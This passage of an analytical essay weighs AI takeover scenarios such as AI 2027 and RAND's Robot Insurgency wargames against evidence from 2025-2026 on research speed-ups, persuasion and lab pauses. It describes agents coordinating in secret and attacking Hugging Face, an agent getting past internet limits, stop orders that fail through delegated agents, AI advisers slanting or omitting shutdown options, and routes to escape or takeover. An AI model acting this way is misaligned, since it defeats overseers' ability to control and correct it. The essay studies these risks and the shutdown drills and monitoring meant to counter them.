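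Accurate briefings matter just as much. By December 2027 in AI 2027, senior officials get much of their advice from the AI they ought to be watching. RAND could explore that danger in Robot Insurgency by having an AI system draft the committee's options and leave out the most effective way to shut the agents down. If no player asked what was missing, the game would show that the kind of hidden control over the agenda that Boudreaux describes can work on experienced officials.

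Because RAND wrote loss of control into the script, running the game 400 times would provide no more evidence of its likelihood than running it four times. Girven, of RAND, said the series aimed for preparedness, not prediction. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI, but they based this on how far the agents had spread in the scenario. The same people might have been quite confident if RAND had confined the agents to one company's warehouse robots.

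The game is better evidence about the powers officials lack. Players in all four groups asked for targeted shutdowns, including the group made up entirely of officials, who should have known if the government could already do this. All four groups also raised the need for a back channel to China, which the two governments would have to set up before a crisis. Players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and said it might need help from AI companies, where most of the specialists work.

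Even here, nearly every game will produce a list of gaps, because the notetakers look for missing capabilities and plans, including some that players only imply. The list doesn't show which gap would make the most difference to fill. Smith and colleagues planned to find out by running the scenario again with one gap filled, for example by letting players identify the attacker quickly. If players who knew the attacker from the first day still couldn't agree on which systems to shut down, slow attribution would not have been the main problem.

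### The same gaps under other scripts

A gap that appears in several scenarios is less likely to result from one scenario's details. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a game that RAND ran six times, which begins before anyone has lost control of an AI. China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months, while an American company claims to have AGI already and asks Washington for support. Players again wanted rapid analysis of AI threats, and they needed a credible way to check the company's claim.

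Attribution was also slow in the seven games that RAND describes in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, although none involved a rogue AI. In the games, China stirs up American anger about AI and job losses, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. Better tools for tracing an attack would therefore help even a government that thought rogue AI very unlikely.

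A 2026 RAND report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios: energy in Europe, energy on the Korean Peninsula, Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. Robot Insurgency was not included. The report covers what players thought they would need in a period when governments might lose legitimacy, economies might become unstable and people might lose technical control. This includes preparations to make beforehand and the decisions likely to matter most once the crisis began. RAND assumed in every game that AGI advances faster than governance, so citing these games as evidence that governments will be too slow would be circular.

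RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, also from 2026, reports the economic findings from 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment benefits could respond. The government would then collect less income tax just as people needed more help from it. Adopting AI faster to keep pace with China could make this worse, but slowing down could make the United States fall behind economically and politically, and players found no easy way to avoid both problems.

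Players also worried repeatedly that a few companies controlling the most advanced AI could resist oversight, capture political processes and concentrate wealth. As in the Centre for Future Generations' Big AI scenario, the companies would gain the power, and their AI might do exactly what they wanted. The players' concern doesn't show how often companies would succeed. But players in Robot Insurgency expected AI companies to help, and a government that needs a company's staff to investigate an attack will have trouble investigating the company itself. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AI without relying on what its developers report, and that they prepare plans for dealing with dominant firms, up to emergency intervention.

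AI companies are preparing for a similar crisis. The Axios report describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. This is close to the first turn of Robot Insurgency, but the executives are focusing on Congress. They are hurrying to educate its members because they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the catastrophe. Much of that is ordinary lobbying, though it is the kind of influence that RAND's players feared. OpenAI said it doesn't treat the scenarios it rehearses as inevitable.

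Adding together the totals in the 2026 reports could count some games twice, because both sets of 26 include Business and Civil Society games and their dates overlap. Another RAND report covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026 that took place in Europe or used European scenarios, and some of these may also be among the loss-of-control games. RAND has run many more games than it has reported on in detail. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

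### A year before the attack

Two of the Robot Insurgency groups discussed what could have been done earlier, including installing shutdown switches, but by then they knew that an attack was coming. In a game that began a year before the deaths in Los Angeles, when companies were still installing AI agents, players would have to make the same choices without knowing that.

Of RAND's published games, Tsunami comes closest to covering the decision to install AI systems. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (RAND, 2025) describes a game in which national leaders decide how to develop AGI and integrate it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. But companies and local utilities own most of the machines in Robot Insurgency, so a game about installing them would need players who never attend the Principals Committee, such as the manager of a water company,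 the firm selling the agents, a regulator and an insurer.

Suppose the water company plans to let AI agents run its pumps and to dismiss the crew who can run them by hand. Keeping the crew costs $3 million a year. If the crew would prevent $100 million of damage in an attack, they are worth keeping when the chance of an attack is above 3% a year. But if the company would pay for only $20 million of that damage and its customers would suffer the rest, the company would save money by dismissing the crew whenever the chance was below 15%.

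In Robot Insurgency, the attack has already happened, so all the players want backups. It is much harder to know whether they would have paid for backups a year earlier, when they would have had to argue about how likely an attack was, a question the game leaves out. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may become a persistent part of life as AI agents enter economic and technical systems. He would judge AI by its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, the water company should count the $3 million as part of the cost of its agents.

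The regulator could also limit the agents' access to systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends giving agents no access to a system until a "stand-down drill" has shown that they stop when told to and can then no longer use their tools. The drill should test agents working as a team, because a group may find ways around a restriction that a single agent would miss.

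A stop order can fail without anyone noticing. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military operator who suspends a logistics system and sees a confirmation on the screen, while another agent the system had delegated work to keeps redirecting shipments. The article proposes that defence organisations also prove that their staff can continue essential work without the AI. The water company's regulator could similarly require a weekend without agents before anyone loses a job. If the water supply failed, the company would learn that it already depended on the agents, and it could still ask the crew for help. The weekend would reveal less about the agents' goals, since a misaligned agent might recognise the drill.

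There might also be warnings during the year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a five-level scale that starts at Level 0, normal operation. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in everyday use, and Level 3 means several incidents with a consistent pattern. Robot Insurgency skips these stages, but they would fill most of the earlier game. At Level 2, the water company might hear that a pump agent in another state had ignored an order to stop. The vendor would say it had fixed the fault, and the manager would have to decide whether one incident justified delaying a project that saved $3 million a year.

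The designers would still have to decide whether the agents were hostile. If they were hostile in every run, refusing to install them would always be right, and the game would understate the drawbacks of caution. The designers could let chance decide, as the AI Futures Project does. In some runs the agents would then not be hostile, and the manager would have to explain to an angry city council why the company had kept paying a crew that never had to run the pumps.

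## Check the assumptions against evidence from 2025 and 2026

A game's designers can let dice decide whether an AI is hostile, but they can now check some of their other assumptions against evidence. Since AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, researchers have measured how fast AI improves, how much work AI companies delegate to it and how well it persuades people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also had to decide how to respond after its agents attacked another company.

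### Is AI research speeding up on schedule?

The race ending depends on AI making AI research many times faster during 2027. At a slower pace, people would have more time to check the AI's work. AI Futures Project never treated the date as firm. It explained in a November 2025 note that when it published the scenario, 2027 was its most likely year for AGI and its median forecasts were somewhat later.

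In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace held from April 2025 onwards, the events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen in about May 2029.

The 65% is an average of very different things. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that it relies on test scores and the construction of data centres. The grade for uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to the companies' own work, was only 17%. One of the graders replied that this was mostly because the team had changed its mind about how large the speed-up already was, and less about how quickly it was growing. AI 2027's figure for early 2025 was too high because, when the scenario was published, the team didn't know about a METR study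 in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario.

Nobody had good data on uplift. A commenter on the grading pointed out that individual users of one Anthropic model had reported speed-ups ranging from 30% to 700%, and AI Futures Project replied that it wished it had better estimates.

AI Futures Project's forecasts moved a long way, first later and then earlier. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again in August.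 In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

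Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration.

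Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which would put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on which estimate a reader accepts. It applies METR's 80% to every estimate, which is a simplification because METR made that guess about its main estimate.

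| Basis of the estimate | Total pace compared with before | Pace due to AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | About 1.1 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | About 1.3 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | About 1.7 |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | About 2.5 |

Using the second row instead of the third removes much of the reason for the sudden change of forecast. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent climb look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

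Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair, but the removal leaves officials relying on the judgement of a few people who say they disagreed among themselves.

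METR's finding concerns work that a computer can grade automatically. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that progress on "messy" tasks might be slower. The finding therefore applies more directly to designing Agent-5, which includes a lot of work a computer could grade, than to persuading a general to give up control of his weapons.

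### Could the acceleration feed itself?

Progress can double in speed without being able to keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out a condition for when it could. They use A for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to reach the same ability, and C for the AI's capabilities. Ȧ is the rate at which people and AIs find improvements to A. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, growth feeds itself if

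ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how past discoveries affect later ones, and it is usually well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. The product measures the loop that AI 2027 depends on, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds more improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.4, that a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, and that a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress fades unless the company keeps adding people and chips. If AI becomes twice as useful to researchers, so that the 0.5 rises to 1, the total is 1.2 and progress speeds up even if the company adds no more of either.

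Cunningham and his co-authors concluded from published data that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough. They estimated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, but that the gain since the launch of coding agents was roughly 9% per point. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of about 2.4 and 15% to about 4. However, they had ample evidence that the 9% was rising.

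They published in September, two months before METR's report. Lifland and colleagues think each point must recently have added more to research speed than it used to, so the 9% may already be out of date. The two results are still compatible. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic's compute could still have been growing at its old rate, and Cunningham's condition is about what would happen if it stopped growing.

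Some people who accept METR's findings still doubt the new date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that others were treating a possibility as the baseline. An earlier sceptic forecast in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. METR's report makes that forecast look doubtful, though this depends on what "meaningfully" means.

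### Fast research and slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that institutions adopt new technology slowly however fast researchers improve it. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners reorganised buildings and work around it. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, made a similar point about AI 2027. He said that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on one in the Guardian.

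The AI Futures Project replied in July 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Sales since then have supported its side. You and Bye (2026) found in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Few companies of that size have grown so quickly.

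But revenue measures only how much customers buy. A law firm can quickly buy a thousand AI subscriptions and still have a partner read every contract. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept these sales figures and reply that the slow part, reorganising the firm so that nobody needs to read the contracts, has barely begun.

AI 2027 also requires fast adoption by only one institution until late 2027. That institution is an AI company using its own product, and it has the skills, chips and motive to adopt AI before anyone else. METR's findings suggest that this part of the story is realistic. Slow adoption matters more in 2028, when AI-run factories spread through the special economic zones and commanders hand weapons over to AI. Cunningham and his co-authors think political and regulatory limits could slow deployment substantially even if AI research begins to accelerate by itself. A reader persuaded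 by Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept the chapters about OpenBrain but expect the robot factories at least a decade later, which would leave Agent-5 dependent in the meantime on people who might change their minds.

### How much work have people handed over?

An institution can take advice from an AI, let it draft work for people to approve, or give it authority to act. Statistics about "use" can easily combine the three. In the invented budget case, for example, the minister used the system just as much when six economists checked its forecasts as when nobody did.

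The best evidence again comes from Anthropic, which surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025. They said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that many worried about losing deeper skills such as writing and criticising code. A year later, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

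The 26% is work that Claude leads under human supervision, which is some way short of authority to act. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, and a model might credit itself with leading a project when a researcher had chosen the question and rejected bad plans. Human raters could make the opposite mistake and give the model too little credit, but they would not share its blind spots.

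In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and much less by contributing on its own, though there were signs that independent work would soon matter more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports that human researchers remain in control of the process. In AI 2027, by contrast, most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute much by June 2027.

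The staff's estimates of their own productivity are far higher. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised a staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

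But a 12-fold speed-up for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be true. Suppose AI makes some kinds of work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. To double the overall pace, it has to speed up about 55% of the work. The other 45% then takes up roughly nine-tenths of everyone's time. People would mostly be doing what AI can't, and the company would need them badly. thezvi describes the remaining work as mostly "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying.

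The 26% figure and the 12-fold estimate measure how much AI does, but dependence is about what would happen without it. The AI Futures Project's milestones come closer to measuring dependence because each describes a choice between losing the AI and losing the people. An AI company reaches the first milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. A manager could test how close the company is by switching Claude off for a week and seeing which projects stop, although a company in a race has an obvious reason not to try.

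All of this concerns programmers and researchers at one firm, but the grants of power that decide the race ending come from senior officials and commanders. Rules about military AI deal mainly with authority to act. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and it applies to weapons rather than to software that drafts a commander's options. An AI on the combined path could follow such a rule for a long time without losing influence, if the general who gave final approval had seen only the plans it wrote.

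### Would officials be as easy to persuade as donors?

Agent-5 gets much of its power by winning over officials. In some settings, AI may already be more persuasive than human experts. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more impressive because people had to give up money, not just change an answer on a questionnaire.

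This answers part of an objection from players of the AI Futures exercises, that real AIs wouldn't be as persuasive as the ones in their games. It is weaker evidence that an AI could persuade a cabinet. A canvasser does well if a few more strangers in every hundred agree to give, and it doesn't matter which ones. Agent-5 has to persuade particular people, and a system three times as good as a canvasser on average could still fail with the one general whose consent it requires. Officials also have staff, and opponents who gain by finding the flaw in a plan, while people deciding whether to give to a charity rarely have either.

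Over time, an official could come to trust the AI more, or the official's staff could catch it giving slanted advice. Six months of good advice gives an official a better reason to trust the adviser than any single argument could, and AI 2027 relies more on this kind of trust than on eloquence. But six months also gives the staff time to notice a pattern. Suppose the AI makes 600 recommendations in that time and slants 12 of them. If the staff check one in ten at random and always recognise a slanted one, they have about a 72% chance of catching at least one, though they may take it for an honest mistake. Finding out which effect is stronger would require an experiment lasting months, with advisers that are right most of the time and participants who have colleagues to consult.

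AI persuasion has a less alarming record outside experiments, at least up to 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, and Alexander counted this among its misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer systems, so the miss doesn't refute their result. People who hear from many sides may be harder to persuade, which would make an official briefed only by the AI more vulnerable than the public.

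### What did people do after a warning?

Agent-4's takeover depends on people seeing signs of danger and carrying on. Real signs appeared in 2026, when METR published the *Progress Report* on its first study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing about it.

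OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks after the period this progress report covers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI didn't know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

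The agents' secret cooperation has a simpler explanation than a hidden plan. OpenAI was testing them, and the investigators thought their main motive was to understand how the test would be scored. That makes them more like AI 2027's Agent-3, which wants to look good, than Agent-4, which wants power. This isn't very comforting, because agents that wanted only a good result still broke into another company together.

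OpenAI did stop some of its work. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). After another agent got past restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any work in which they use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety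 tests*).

OpenAI, a leading company, accepted delays that OpenBrain's committee rejects by six votes to four. This counts against the assumption that competitors will always keep racing, but the two cases differ. After its agents attacked an outside firm, OpenAI could hardly deny that something had gone wrong, whereas the committee has only ambiguous test results. The first pauses were also short, and a two-week pause sets a company back much less than returning to an older model while a rival is two months behind.

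Cancelling a launch is also a different decision from the one the committee makes in AI 2027. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally, and a real company could likewise cancel a launch but keep using the model on its own projects. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased. A real pause is comparable to the one in AI 2027 if the company has stopped using the model, and the broad pause that OpenAI announced in September comes much closer to that than the cancelled launch does.

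No one outside the company decided on these pauses either. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but only what happened from 7 to 13 July, and three people had six days on its premises. METR has since called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last such warning. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

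Anthropic's case is closer to that of the fictional committee, because the evidence is open to argument. The company has set itself an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra as thinking that by the autumn Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" its own policy describes. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands. A threshold gives little protection if the company that would have to slow down also decides when it has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

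In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, disagreed. When Amodei wrote the essay, Anthropic was moving at about twice its old speed, and METR was inside the company taking measurements. Amodei may well have been sincere. A company that expects its rivals to carry on has a reason to ask for a general slowdown and to keep going until it gets one. The members who vote to keep Agent-4 are in much the same position.

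By November the warnings had become more urgent. According to thezvi, Christiano, whose 2019 essay described AIs that gain influence by being useful, now thought a takeover possible within six to twelve months and wanted companies to pause until alignment and security were much better. Lifland feared that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use phrases like this as a euphemism for extinction and others for something as mild as gradual disempowerment. An official who took Lifland's warning to mean extinction might look for weapons or escaped agents, while one who took it to mean the point of no return in AI 2027 would have to look at who could still refuse the AI's advice.

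## Work out how much one story or game can show

Measurements can support or weaken a single assumption, but how much weight an official should give a whole scenario or finished game depends on what the official wants from it. An exercise can show that a course of events is coherent, reveal overlooked problems, let officials rehearse a decision, or help estimate how likely an outcome is. An exercise that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

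### Four uses of an exercise

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, Rubel considers a game valid if it matches reality well enough to help with the problem at hand. By that standard, a game can be valid for finding gaps in a plan but not for forecasting.

Edward Parson, who built simulations of climate diplomacy, assessed the possible uses of games in a 1996 chapter, *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, which Smith and colleagues cite in their report on Robot Insurgency. According to a 2007 summary on the blog A Horse of Peas, he thought games were best at prompting new ideas, and he saw promise in using them to combine technical, political and economic knowledge. He had doubts about using them to teach officials the essence of a complex problem, because that works only if the designers have built in something true, important and lasting that the officials don't already understand better. He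 found games unsuitable for most experiments because complex games are so hard to repeat under controlled conditions.

| Use | What it requires | Is one run enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a course of events is coherent | A cause for every step, and no contradictions | Yes, and a written story will do |
| Finding overlooked problems | Players who know different parts of the problem, and a frank debriefing | Often, though more groups find more problems |
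| Rehearsing a decision | The people who would really decide, under similar pressure | Yes, for the people who took part |
| Estimating probability | Many independent runs, typical players, and rules that don't favour one ending | No |

Estimating probability has requirements similar to those PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, sets for any good wargame: believable play, the right players, enough repetitions, and scenarios that don't predetermine the outcome. A rehearsal can work without meeting all of them. Epstein (2026), who co-wrote a 2025 survey of 16 people who run crisis exercises, reports in *Thumb on the scale* that they agreed on the importance of clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing but declined to call realism essential.

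Parson tried his own method in July 1995, when 25 participants spent three days playing four powers negotiating over the climate. In *A Global Climate-Change Policy Exercise* (Parson, 1996), he ruled out prediction and hypothesis testing as goals. The players still surprised him. His script had Europe panicking over a new Little Ice Age, but the European players rejected the premise because they decided they were rich enough to adapt. He had wanted to take everyone through the same decisions twice under different scenarios, but there wasn't time, so he had nothing to compare the players' choices with.

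### Why a detailed story is less likely

The briefing for Parson's players described a 2005 in which a new American administration had lost interest in the climate in 1997 and the European Union had admitted six new members in 2002. In reality, Bill Clinton stayed in office until 2001, and ten countries joined the EU in 2004. The briefing was right that the EU would grow but wrong about the number and the year, the kind of details that make a briefing feel like history.

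A detailed story is persuasive partly because it gives a cause for each event, so readers accept each step and rarely consider how likely all the steps are together. Suppose a takeover story needs five assumptions: one company leads, its AI is misaligned, the AI hides this, officials dismiss the warning signs, and the next AI shares the same aims. If each is 70% likely given the earlier ones, the probability that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Adding that the officials vote 6–4 in October makes the story more vivid but can only lower its probability.

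The total is very sensitive to the guesses. It would be 59% with 90% for each step, and 3% with 50%. People can also easily guess too low for a later step if they forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. Commanders giving an AI control of their weapons seems implausible today, but less so if they have already followed its advice for a year.

An unlikely story can have a fairly likely ending, because other stories may lead to the same ending. A misaligned AI might gain power through its official roles, escape and build up strength in hiding, or find a foreign government to host it. If these three routes were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³). These numbers are illustrative, and 27% is probably too high, because all three routes require a misaligned AI and so are not independent. If there were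 a 20% chance of such an AI, and each route then independently worked half the time, each would still have a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to about 18%.

A critic who shows that the details of AI 2027 are improbable has therefore said little about the chance of a takeover. To justify a much lower estimate of that chance, the critic has to challenge an assumption that most routes to takeover share.

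### What four identical endings can rule out

If four groups independently play a game with an open ending and all four lose control of the AI, other endings could still occur in up to about 53% of runs (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, four runs in a row would miss them about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Ten identical endings would lower the bound to 26%, and it would take 29 to get it below 10%.

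Runs that share a script, a facilitator and a kind of player tell us less than this. A common approximation is that *n* runs are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how alike the runs are because of what they share. If ρ is 0.5, four runs are worth 1.6 independent ones, and 400 runs are worth only about two. Playing the same script again gives a more precise answer about how that script ends. To learn whether the ending would survive outside it, designers have to change the script, the facilitator or the players.

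The same three facilitators ran all 43 games of Intelligence Rising, and the finding that no team delayed a launch over imminent safety concerns relies on their memories. By this arithmetic, such delays would occur in at most about 7% of games, but only if the games were independent and the facilitators remembered them accurately.

Small samples are much better for finding problems than for finding trends. If a third of groups would notice a certain gap in the government's plans, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of four independent groups will notice it. Four runs of Robot Insurgency can therefore produce a useful list of gaps, even though RAND scripted the crisis. Smith and colleagues will not look for trends or judge which policies are best until they have enough runs of a single scenario.

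### How exercises mislead

Designers can build their beliefs into the rules without noticing. Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* is a game for five teams in a world inspired by AI 2027. Players read in the instructions that their actions will change the world's trajectory, but that trajectory already includes the discovery, in late 2027, of an advanced AI that schemes against its creators. If the players then spend the last rounds fighting a hostile AI, the briefing may be the reason. A finding that already appears in the briefing or the rulebook is a sign of this problem. Lawfare warns that a sponsor can also steer a game towards a result that justifies a programme. It recommends controlled experiments, in which designers compare groups that play under different conditions.

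Players from one community bring its expectations to the game. If they have all read AI 2027, they may agree in the debriefing that a rogue AI would win, but they might have said the same before playing. A short questionnaire beforehand would show whether they already believed it. Without one, a reader can look at how the organisers recruited the players and whether any of them had a reason to disagree.

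Referees can also let moves succeed too easily. Epstein analysed nine games about the Hugging Face attack. Scripted players stated each move's odds of success, which averaged 58.5%, but the average chance of success under the game's rules was 74.3%. One reason is that the rules add a bonus to the die roll when a move has more arguments for it than against it. A move with stated odds of 60% and a bonus of two succeeds 70% of the time. A takeover that needed five independent moves would succeed about 7% of the time at the players' average odds and about 23% at the rules' average. Readers should be suspicious if moves succeed more often than even the players proposing them say they should.

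Memorable games also get more attention than dull ones. If AIs take over in six of 30 games, and somebody writes up all six but only four of the other 24, takeovers will appear in 60% of the published accounts although they happened in 20% of the games. A collection of exciting accounts that doesn't give the total number of games may have this bias.

### Language models as players

Researchers can get more runs by letting language models play. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played 48 games about a crisis near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

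The simulated discussions were a bigger problem. The imaginary teammates kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and making them all pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect. A committee like this would be unlikely to split 6–4 over whether to keep using Agent-4. These models are old now, but the result shows why designers should check whether simulated officials can disagree before using them to study a vote.

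*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same actions as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' about 17–33% of the time. The models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation and contained little adversarial reasoning, although both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. The students were not experienced officials, so a model that disagreed with them wasn't necessarily playing badly, but its games would be poor evidence of what people would do.

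Models also differ, though *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which all five models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, found that models behaved much as older ones had in a simpler game, where Google's was ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. A thousand games with one model are therefore a bit like a thousand games with one person, so ρ could be high.

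A language model's differences from people matter less if it plays the AI. It may be a better stand-in for a future AI than a person is, and it can make plans much faster. However, developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so a model might play a misaligned AI too gently. Designers could compare its plans with those of human players before relying on it.

### Language models as referees

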